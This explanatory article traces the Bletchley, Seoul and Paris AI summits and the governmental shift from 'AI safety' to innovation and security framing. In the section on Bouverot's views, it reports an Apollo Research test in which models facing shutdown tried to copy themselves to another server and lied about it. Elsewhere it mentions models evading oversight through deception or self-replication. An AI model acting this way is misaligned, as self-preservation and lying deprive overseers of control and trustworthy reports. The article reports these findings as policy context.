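# The February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit and the move away from "AI safety" in government language

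## The AI safety summits before Paris

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of international meetings on AI for heads of government, ministers, technology companies and researchers. Britain held the first, called the "AI Safety Summit", in November 2023, and ran the second with South Korea in May 2024. Within ten months of the Paris summit, the British and American government institutes that test AI models had dropped the word "safety" from their names, as had the international network that links such institutes.

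In the summit documents, "AI safety" means preventing advanced AI from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents, or loss of human control. The systems in question are usually called "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "AI security", the term governments came to prefer in 2025, means protection against AI-enabled crime and threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and weapons development. The two terms overlap heavily on misuse, but loss of control fits much more easily under "AI safety" than under "AI security".

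### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, convened the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre during the Second World War. About 150 people took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included the United States, China, and France and India, which later co-hosted the Paris summit.

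The governments wrote that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, either from "intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase means that a system might pursue something its makers did not want and that people might be unable to stop it. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they said that "serious, even catastrophic, harm" was possible.

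The declaration also covered subjects other than catastrophe. Its signatories began with the benefits of AI for health, education and the climate. They listed fairness, privacy and bias among the matters that need attention, and they endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The agenda for action near the end made it a safety document. Its two items were to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to build national policies in response to them. The governments took on no binding duties under either.

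Participants did not agree about which dangers should come first. In its summary as chair, the UK government recorded a view that misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were especially pressing, and another that AI's effects on democracy, human rights and equality might themselves be an urgent threat. Some participants suggested going much further than the declaration by turning voluntary promises into law and requiring developers to prove a model safe before release. Another proposal was for governments to test models early in training. The participants left these ideas for later "AI Safety Summits" in South Korea and France, though neither host kept that title.

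On the second day, several governments and the leading companies agreed on a plan for state-led testing of new models before release. The countries present also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio to chair it. This became the International AI Safety Report, which was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

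### The safety institutes

Testing needed staff who could do it, and few governments had any. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, turning an existing government taskforce into a permanent body. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its first evaluations were to cover four areas:

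- "dual-use" capabilities, meaning those that could help someone commit cybercrime or make a chemical or biological weapon;
- effects on society, including bias, privacy harms and manipulation;
- the strength of the safeguards built into AI systems, and how well those systems resist attack;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

The institute had no power to regulate and would not certify any model as safe. Companies still decided whether to release their models. Ministers wrote that "Both AI safety and security are in scope", so security was part of the institute's work from the start. Under the heading "system safety and security", they mostly meant protecting the AI systems themselves, for instance from attackers who break a model's safeguards or exploit poorly protected weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). They covered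 the national-security dangers that "security" later came to mean mainly under dual-use capabilities.

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced her country's own institute at the same summit on 1 November, Rappler reported. It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for the "safety, security, and testing" of models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also support the work President Biden had assigned to the department in an executive order earlier that week.

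Japan followed with its own institute in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats the British, American and Japanese institutes as a single type of body, a technical government office with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their resources were very uneven. Britain had committed about £100 million up to 2030, while the American institute had $10 million for 2024–25 and roughly a dozen staff.

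The institute model drew differing criticisms before Paris. Araujo and colleagues reported complaints that the institutes specialised too much and might neglect national competitiveness and innovation, but also that they might neglect fairness and bias. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues also noted that France had put more weight on innovation in planning its summit, and they thought it might lead to a "second wave" of institutes with broader aims.

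### Seoul, May 2024

By the second summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, safety was no longer the sole theme. The hosts called it the AI Seoul Summit, leaving "safety" out of the name. National leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met the next. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union recognised that "AI safety, innovation, and inclusivity are inter-related goals". Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a longer ministers' statement. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, sent representatives to Seoul but signed neither document.

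The second text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), has a section on each of the three themes in its title. Most of the material on innovation and inclusivity would have suited any later summit. The innovation section covers public investment, AI in public services and industry, and access to AI resources for small firms and universities. The inclusivity section covers education, linguistic diversity and a fairer share of the benefits for developing countries.

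Safety still has the most numbered paragraphs, with six against four on innovation and three on inclusivity, and the section is in some respects more specific than anything from Bletchley. Ministers recognised that "severe risks" could come from models that meaningfully help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight through deception or by replicating themselves without permission. They also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks would become severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit.

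At Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to publish a safety framework by the time of the French summit. Each was to assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, during training. It would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how it chose them. It would also say how it planned to keep risks below those thresholds and what would happen if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

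That last promise was weaker than it sounds, because each company defined its own thresholds, though with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and nobody could penalise a company for breaking it. Bengio welcomed the promises in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Still, the companies had accepted a written test with a deadline, and outsiders could at least check whether a framework existed.

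The leaders at Seoul also agreed to link their institutes. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) sets out their "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. The United States chaired the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. The US Department of Commerce's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists the initial members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

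The work was technical and modest at first. American, British and Singaporean experts led a joint trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, testing its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, which makes it harder for countries to rely on one another's tests. At the same meeting, the Biden administration announced a taskforce under the American safety institute to test models for national-security risks, with members from agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. The institute therefore had a large security role two months before Donald Trump returned to office.

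### January 2025

By the time of the Paris summit, new governments had taken office in both countries that had founded the first institutes. Labour won the British election in July 2024, and Keir Starmer became prime minister. Labour had promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, which Sunak's government had avoided, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that it had yet to act.

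On 13 January 2025 Starmer's government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of fifty recommendations by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit. Clifford focused on growth and adoption. He wanted a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI research by 2030, special zones with faster planning approval for data centres, and much wider use of AI in public services. The government said it would take all fifty recommendations forward. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote in his introduction that Britain should lead in "seizing the opportunities of AI, as we have done on AI safety" (quoted by Ritchie and colleagues). Clifford also recommended that the government keep supporting the safety institute and help it grow, but ministers now presented AI mainly as a source of economic growth.

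The US government changed its policy more abruptly. On 20 January, the day he took office, Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training and share the results of safety tests. Three days later he signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Neither step closed the American safety institute, but its future was now up to the new administration, because Congress had never established it in law and much of its work came from the revoked order.

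Also on 20 January, DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, released R1, a "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. By DeepSeek's own figures, it performed about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, a leading OpenAI model of the time. Anyone could download and run it. DeepSeek had earlier said that the final training run of R1's underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding prior research and experiments. American export controls were supposed to keep the most advanced chips out of China, and many investors had assumed that a model this good required enormous spending. On 27 January Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost close to $600 billion in market value. Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

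R1 sharpened the sense of a race with China, but it cannot explain much of the change in policy. The British plan came out a week before the model. Trump's replacement order preceded the market panic, and Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order. R1 did change the setting for the Paris summit, because American officials could now point to a Chinese competitor close behind, and governments elsewhere could hope that a capable model might cost less than they had thought. DeepSeek was not among the sixteen companies that had made the Seoul commitments.

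Safety work from the earlier summits continued in the weeks before Paris. On 29 January, Bengio and his co-authors published the first full International AI Safety Report, which covered malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects such as job losses. On 7 February, three days before the Paris summit opened, the UK government updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to list more organisations that had agreed to the commitments.

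## How the French organisers recast the summit

By then the French organisers had spent about a year preparing a different kind of meeting. In early 2024 President Emmanuel Macron asked Anne Bouverot to run it as his special envoy. Bouverot has a doctorate in AI, had once headed the mobile-phone industry's international association, and was co-chairing a government commission on French AI policy. By July 2024 she was publicly calling the event the "AI Action Summit". This was before Trump won the American election, and seven months before his vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris audience that he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

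### Why "action" replaced "safety"

Bouverot's commission delivered its report to Macron in March 2024. Its members were sceptical of the dangers that had dominated Bletchley, as Pouget (2024) explained in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary. They called existential risks from powerful systems hypothetical, and suspected that talk of such risks served to justify rules that would protect the leading AI companies, most of them American, from new competitors. Biden's executive order, for instance, required American providers of computing power to tell their government when foreigners trained powerful models. The commission called this an attempt to slow down foreign AI, ease economic espionage and reinforce American domination, though Biden had imposed reporting duties on American developers too. It preferred to stress the concentration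 of power over AI, disruption to jobs, and the loss of languages and cultures.

France also had an interest in protecting Mistral AI, its leading developer, which had built its strategy around open-source models that anyone can download and adapt. The French government had joined Mistral in lobbying for softer rules on powerful models in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and by Pouget's account almost stopped the law from passing. He thought a message of openness could win over many countries, because their biggest worry was missing out on AI, but only if France showed it wanted to do more than protect its own firms. He also advised against simply denying the risks discussed at Bletchley, because France had signed the Bletchley declaration and the AI Act was going to regulate misuse and loss of control anyway.

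Bouverot gave her reasons in July 2024 on the Washington AI Network (2024), a podcast on AI policy. She said safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which stops people from "being on the front foot". She chose "action" because after two summits the hosts had to show they were "not just meeting to meet". She thought governments should stop collecting "incremental voluntary commitments" and offer something concrete, above all access to computing power, data and practical training for countries with little of their own.

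Bouverot did not propose to drop safety testing. She wanted governments to publish their test results, except those bearing on national security. When the podcast's host objected that nobody checks voluntary commitments, she proposed writing technical standards and having companies report publicly on how well they met them.

She was much less interested in frontier models themselves. She asked what "red teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or frontier models could mean to citizens around the world. She argued that chatbots were not critical systems, since losing access to one is annoying but does not delay a flight. She thought careful procedures belonged in industries such as aviation, once they put a model to use. This is a reasonable approach to unreliable software, but it does little about the misuse that governments had discussed at Bletchley, because a model that helps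 someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not any industry uses it.

She was blunter about loss of control, a possibility the Paris agenda did not mention. Shortly before the summit, she said there was "no evidence of that risk today". In December 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had reported an experiment in which leading models faced shutdown in a fictional scenario. Some tried and failed to copy themselves to another server, and some lied about it when questioned. The test was contrived and far from a real escape, but it is hard to call the result no evidence at all. In an article published three days after the summit, Bouverot (2025) herself listed "a loss of control" among the concerns raised by AI.

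She also denied that France had started the trend, saying, "We didn't make that change in the global discourse." She said Bletchley had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment" and that the debate had since moved on by itself.

### Five themes and a larger guest list

The organisers divided the programme into five themes. According to Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, a law firm's summary, they had the following aims:

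- public-interest AI: to build open public infrastructure for AI that brings social, economic and environmental benefits;
- the future of work: to promote uses of AI that improve both productivity and well-being;
- innovation and culture: to support innovation across the economy, especially in the cultural and creative industries;
- trust in AI: to strengthen the mechanisms for building trust, "based on an objective scientific consensus on safety and security issues";
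- global governance: to shape international arrangements for AI.

Safety therefore kept a place, but as Neuillé (2025) observed in *From Safety To Action*, trust was no longer central to the event. Sessions on the five themes also ran in parallel, so no participant could attend them all. The French Foreign Ministry's programme page, *AI Action Summit*, lists three overall objectives: "independent, safe and reliable AI" for a wide range of users, AI that does less damage to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. In the first objective, "safe" describes a product that people can rely on. The severe risks from frontier models that ministers had set out at Seoul do not appear among the objectives.

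There was still a good case for a wider agenda. Araujo and colleagues pointed out that every safety institute that existed by autumn 2024 belonged to a high-income country or to the EU. Few governments had signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul. France invited far more people than Britain had to Bletchley. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state. Bouverot told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that the summit's venue, the Grand Palais exhibition hall, could not hold everyone who wanted to come. Macron co-chaired the summit with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, which Neuillé saw as an effort to give emerging powers more influence over AI. CSIS thought that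 having so many guests made agreement much harder to reach.

France also gave more attention to harms that Bletchley had treated as secondary. Some researchers had complained about that treatment since 2023. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that worry about existential risk had "drowned out a lot of the other types of concerns". Bouverot told the Washington AI Network that some jobs would disappear and others would appear, but that about 80 per cent would change and workers would need retraining. She did not expect countries to agree on common rules for this, but wanted them to copy what worked elsewhere, such as Germany's practice of consulting trade unions about new technology.

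The environment had a larger part. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling. Outsiders struggle to estimate the damage because companies often do not disclose how long they trained a model, and data-centre operators do not publish how much energy their chips use. In her opening address, Bouverot said AI's "current trajectory is unsustainable". France and two UN agencies launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI with the support of 11 countries and 37 technology companies. Its members mainly promised to develop common measurements of AI's environmental impact, and CSIS found no substantial environmental commitments in what governments agreed.

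### Investment pledges and Macron's speech

The largest announcements concerned data centres, which would need still more electricity. On 9 February, the eve of the summit, Macron said on French television that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France over the coming years. The money was private, Piquard reported in Le Monde (*IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*). The United Arab Emirates was expected to put between €30 billion and €50 billion into a data-centre campus, and Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, was to contribute €20 billion. The total was a rough figure, since the high and low estimates for the campus alone differed by €20 billion. Macron called it the French equivalent of Stargate, an American infrastructure project announced in January with pledges of $500 billion. The French package was less than a quarter as large, though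 France also has a much smaller economy.

On the second day, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a €200 billion programme. According to CSIS, more than 60 European businesses and investors had pledged €150 billion through a separate initiative called EU AI Champions, and the Commission would add €50 billion. About €20 billion of the total would go to four "AI gigafactories", computing centres for training very large models.

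Public-interest AI, which Bouverot had described as her main aim for the summit, received far less money. France launched a foundation called Current AI with $400 million, less than half of one per cent of the private pledges in France, to pay for public datasets, open-source tools and similar shared resources. Before the summit Bouverot had said that partner governments would provide half of the foundation's money, and industry and philanthropic donors a quarter each. The public-interest AI platform had an unusually broad group of founders for an AI initiative. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, a copy of the summit's final statement, lists them as Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.

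Her commission had hoped for more from the summit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists three initiatives that the commission's report requested: a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organisation that would set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. Current AI came close to the proposed fund. CSIS doesn't mention the other two in its account of the results. The World AI Organisation would have been a much stronger safety measure than anything agreed at Bletchley or Seoul, and the proposal shows that people who thought existential risk was overblown could still favour strict international rules.

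Macron spoke at the end of the first day, 10 February, mostly about speed. He promised to cut red tape for AI infrastructure (Firstpost, *Macron pledges to fast-track AI growth, touts France’s ‘plug, baby, plug’ edge*, 2025). His model was the quick reconstruction of Notre-Dame cathedral after its fire, with a clear timetable that the government would keep to (Hallam, *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*, 2025). Trump had promised in his inaugural address to "drill, baby, drill", and Macron said that France, with its nuclear power stations, could just "plug, baby, plug". He said Europe was back in the race but still moved too slowly to satisfy investors. He wanted simpler EU rules, so that Europe could "resynchronize" with other regions.

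In his foreword to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Macron wrote of "risks and legitimate concerns" about the reliability of information, the protection of rights and unequal access. But CSIS noticed a change in how he described the European approach to AI. Since 2020 the EU had built its policy around fundamental rights, trustworthiness and "human-centric" AI. Macron talked instead about protecting intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS added that the Trump administration "clearly agrees" with this shift towards opportunity and lighter regulation. Macron gave his speech the day before Vance gave his.

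The European Commission was moving in the same direction. Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption* records that von der Leyen promised at the summit to "cut red tape", and that on the same day the Commission published a work programme that included "simplification" of the EU's digital rules. The Commission also said it would reconsider a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI, which had been stuck since 2022. The AI Act stayed in force, and its first bans had taken effect on 2 February. Science|Business reported that Macron again named simplification as a priority for Europe at another AI conference at the Grand Palais in November 2025.

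### What became of the safety work

The earlier summits had left several pieces of safety work for Paris, including the full International AI Safety Report. Araujo and colleagues had expected the report to be presented at the summit, but it came out twelve days earlier, and the organisers planned to discuss it under the trust theme. CSIS counted around 100 side events over about ten days, some run by the French government, and described the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, as "omnipresent" at them. Several of these events dealt with loss of control, which was missing from the main agenda. The leaders, by contrast, said little about safety in their speeches.

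The companies' safety frameworks were also due. Many of the firms that had made the Seoul commitments met the deadline, according to CSIS, which did not say how many. On stage at the summit, they talked about innovation and showed new products, and none presented its framework. Bouverot had said in July that the organisers should "take stock of what has been agreed", and the simplest way to do so would have been to ask each company to explain its framework in public. Belfield had suggested a permanent secretariat for the summits, partly to follow up on company promises between meetings. Without one, that job fell to France as the host, which had other priorities.

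Ministers at Seoul had planned proposals on severe-risk thresholds, but CSIS does not include them among the concrete results it lists for Paris. Those results were the public-interest platform, further work on environmental impact, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

CSIS concluded that AI safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official summit documents. This is a slight overstatement, given the wording of the trust theme and the objectives. On 3 February, just before the summit, France announced INESIA, which Neuillé described as the equivalent of an AI safety institute. China also announced a new body, in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute. Both governments were expanding their capacity for safety work while giving the subject less attention at the summit.

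### Early warnings and a proposed remedy

In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues predicted that Paris would be among the most transformative summits of the series, and warned that the French emphasis on innovation "may be a concerning detour from the summit's original mission". They also saw a possible benefit, since a second wave of institutes with broader aims might appeal to more countries, particularly developing ones such as India, where discussion centred on health, education and agriculture.

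Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, dates the change to Seoul, which he says "subtly foreshadowed the changing consensus" by adding innovation to the agenda. He offers this as background, not as a finding, and innovation was not entirely new at Seoul, since the Bletchley signatories had already endorsed "pro-innovation" regulation. He also writes that the Trump administration's approach "garnered international support" at Paris. That is doubtful as an explanation of how the agenda changed, because the French had chosen their themes before the administration took office.

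Pérez-Urbina studied texts by company leaders and investors. He took two texts by each of seven people, published between 2017 and 2025, and coded every sentence for excessive faith in technology and for how the writer handled concerns about AI. Five of the seven showed more of this faith in their later text. One was Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who in 2020 had explained why Google thought AI needed regulation. In his 2025 text, about the Paris summit, he announced "a golden age of innovation". Two texts per person are weak evidence of a trend, and an article written for a summit about opportunity was likely to be optimistic. Pérez-Urbina cautions that audience and occasion can explain such differences. Still, the study suggests that some industry leaders were changing their tone over the same period as governments.

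In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, written largely before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to keep both agendas. Their thirty co-authors included Bengio, staff of Google DeepMind and researchers at Chinese institutions, though not all of them endorsed every recommendation. They argued that advanced AI should remain the core of the series because no other international forum deals specifically with the most capable systems. They compared the summits with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which succeeded partly because its scope was clearly defined. They feared that broad agendas like the French one would bring in many more technology companies and draw the summits into wider disputes, such as those over social media.

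Velasco and colleagues therefore suggested splitting the meetings into two tracks. In the first, countries with significant AI capabilities and the leading companies would discuss the governance and safety of advanced AI. A committee of these countries would maintain a plan over several years so that a new host could not drop the subject. The second track would cover AI in the public interest, with an agenda set by the host and a much longer guest list. Velasco and colleagues proposed it partly because they accepted that a series devoted only to safety might seem preoccupied with the negative side of AI. The drawback is that membership criteria such as national AI capabilities and concentration of expert talent would exclude most of the countries that France had brought to Paris from discussions about the most dangerous systems.

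## The US vice president's speech

JD Vance addressed the summit on the morning of 11 February, the day after Macron. It was his first major policy speech since becoming vice president three weeks earlier, according to *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. He spoke for fifteen and a half minutes, and the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) is about 2,400 words long.

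Vance said he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", which had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but to talk about "AI opportunity". His hosts had made a similar choice a year earlier. According to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), he endorsed Macron's emphasis on opportunity and told the audience that he liked the "deregulatory flavor" of many conversations at the summit.

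### The four points

Vance announced four main points:

- American leadership: the United States would keep its AI "the gold standard" and be the preferred partner of other countries and businesses.
- Light regulation: "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", so the administration would encourage growth.
- Freedom from ideological bias: nobody should turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship".
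- A "pro-worker growth path": AI should create jobs in the United States and make workers more productive.

The law firm Mintz expected the priorities in Vance's speech to shape the AI action plan that Trump had ordered in January (*Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities*, 2025).

Vance said America wanted "to partner with all of you" and did not need to go it alone, but that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with chips designed and made by Americans. At the time, factories in Taiwan made most of the advanced chips that American companies designed. He said he was troubled by reports that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that".

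Vance predicted that AI "will never replace human beings" and said industry leaders who talked about replacing workers were missing the point. He promised that schools would teach students to supervise AI tools and that workers would have "a seat at the table" in all major federal policy decisions. He also compared AI to the steam engine, which fits poorly with his prediction about jobs, since industrialisation put many skilled workers out of their trades.

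People who disagreed about the rest of the speech shared doubts about this part. Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI and helped build a team there that studied AI's effects on jobs, warned in *Emergency blog post* that there was "no plan to ensure such an outcome right now". The forecaster Wildeford (2025), in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, agreed with Vance on many other points but saw no solid evidence for this one. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, liked the aim but argued in *Expert Comment* that it would take strong unions, antitrust enforcement and government incentives for technology that helps workers do more. Vance mentioned working with labour organisations but announced no measure of this kind.

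### "Hand-wringing about safety"

About seven minutes in, Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, predicted that everyone would quote the line for a long time. Most of the surrounding passage is about electricity and factories. Vance had just said that the AI industry was "hungry for reliable power and high-quality semiconductors", while too many friendly countries were "deindustrializing" and driving reliable power off their grids. After the "hand-wringing" remark, he said that the way to win was by building, from "reliable power plants" to factories for "the chips of the future". He added that he was most excited by AI's basis in the physical economy, and that AI depended on people who work with their hands.

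Vance's contrast between safety and building is odd, because the governments at Bletchley and Seoul had not proposed to limit power plants or chip factories, and a country can build both while testing its models. European countries had closed power stations because of climate and nuclear policies unrelated to the control of AI. Macron, who had offered investors French nuclear power the day before, could have agreed with nearly everything Vance said about energy.

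There was a real disagreement over the environment. Tasioulas and colleagues pointed out that Vance's call for much more energy might conflict with the summit's commitment to making AI sustainable. They also noted his subtler suggestion that AI might one day help people create and store energy if the world first met its short-term needs.

In context, Vance's "hand-wringing" line is narrower than it sounds when quoted alone, but he did not separate useless worry about safety from the useful kind. He had also said in his first two minutes that restricting AI's development now would mean "paralyzing" one of the most promising technologies in generations. His objections to safety are clearer in three arguments he made elsewhere in the speech: that caution would mean losing AI's benefits, that big companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves, and that governments and companies use regulation,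 and AI itself, to control what people can say.

### Caution and its costs

Vance said that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but that it would "never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary". He attributed America's lead to its "open regulatory environment". As evidence, he said that the United States would probably receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028.

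That figure was a forecast, and it does not separate the effect of light regulation from those of American capital markets, universities and existing technology companies. Biden's executive order is a better test, though still a rough one. It had been in force for more than a year when Trump revoked it, and the United States was still, in Vance's words, "the leader in AI". The order had not visibly ended that lead, though stricter rules might have done more damage.

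Vance was more persuasive about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He said it left smaller firms with "endless legal compliance costs" or the risk of huge fines, and that some had blocked European users altogether. These costs fall on small firms because the law applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data. But the Seoul commitments were voluntary and covered only a short list of AI developers, most of them large. A complaint about the GDPR is therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

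Several people who wanted more attention to safety accepted part of Vance's argument. Wildeford agreed that Europe regulated technology too heavily and that good rules are hard to write in advance. Brundage shared some of Vance's concern about bureaucratic processes and broad laws, although he thought the code of practice then being drafted under the EU's AI Act was becoming fairly reasonable. Von der Leyen made the opposing case at the summit, saying that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe", which suggests that a lack of safety could also slow adoption. But she also promised in the same speech to cut red tape.

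The argument depends on governments being able to correct mistakes later. If a government waits a year to regulate a faulty hiring tool, some applicants will suffer, but the government can still act. The Bletchley signatories were worried about "catastrophic" harm, and a government that waits for proof of such harm may act too late. Vance did not argue that such harms were impossible or very unlikely. He called AI one of several things that "could be conceived of as dangerous", then talked only about the danger of holding back.

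Vance ended with a story about a sabre he had held the day before, which had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He described such weapons as "dangerous in the wrong hands" but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". The comparison fits misuse of AI, where the danger depends on who has it, but not loss of control, because a sabre cannot act against the person holding it.

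### Do large companies want safety rules?

Vance said that those "most aggressively demanding" regulation were very often companies with "an incumbent advantage in the market". When such a company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

Economists call this regulatory capture. Compliance usually has large fixed costs, such as lawyers, audits and reports, which a trillion-dollar company will hardly notice but a start-up may be unable to pay. An established company might therefore welcome a costly rule because the rule hurts its challengers more.

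Vance had made the same argument when he was a senator. At a hearing on 11 July 2024, a few days before Trump chose him as his running mate, he said that chief executives of large technology companies often came to Congress to warn of "terrible safety dangers" and ask for quick regulation. He worried that rules passed "under duress from the current incumbents" would favour those companies over consumers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He also said he had several worries about AI himself, and gave the example of chatbots that make it easier for predators to reach children online, which he called "a real concern". In Paris he mentioned online predators again, but only to say that protecting a child from one was different from policing adults' opinions.

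At the hearing, Vance put the argument to Morgan Reed of the App Association, a trade group for small software companies, and Reed agreed. Later in the session, Reed said that if government required a licence to build AI models, the companies with the most lawyers would win, rather than those with the best technology, and "three, four, maybe five competitors" would be left. In its written testimony, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-732*, the association called licensing an artificial barrier to entry and said small businesses stood "to lose the most" from it.

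The association's testimony fits less well with the rest of what Vance said. The association denied that a handful of giants had gained control of the market and opposed government action to restrain them, whereas Vance wanted to stop "massive players" from dominating AI. In 2024 he had praised Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, for her antitrust cases, and he had once called for Google to be broken up. Tasioulas and colleagues thought his concern for fairness should lead to such antitrust action. They doubted the administration would take it, because Khan had left and her successor had signalled a retreat from her policies.

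One could accept the point about incumbents and still want safety rules, because lawmakers can write them to spare small companies. Ryan Calo, another witness at the July hearing, recommended a "tiered system" for privacy and data security, arguing that Google, Meta and Amazon could comply with much stricter rules than a small business could. Biden's order had taken a similar approach to AI by placing its reporting duties on the developers of the largest models. Such rules might still discourage a company growing towards the threshold, but they put the immediate burden on incumbents. John Thune, a Republican senator, told the same hearing that he had introduced a bill with "basic safety and security guardrails" for the highest-risk uses of AI. The bill would not require a licence or government approval.

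The best evidence for Vance's claim that large companies were demanding safety rules comes from May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before the Senate. Altman suggested an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke a licence, as Wildeford recalled in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. This proposal is very close to the scheme Reed feared.

By 2024 the companies' behaviour looked different. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, told senators in September that the heads of leading developers called for regulation in public while their lobbyists arrived "with the goal of killing or hobbling" bills, according to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*. In a recent example, OpenAI, Google and Meta publicly opposed California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take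 precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

Altman's position had changed by the summit. Asked in Paris whether Europe needed more AI regulation, he told Sky News that Europeans could decide for themselves but "don't have to regulate more". He returned to the Senate in May 2025, and *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, which is hostile to him, described him as opposing all meaningful regulation.

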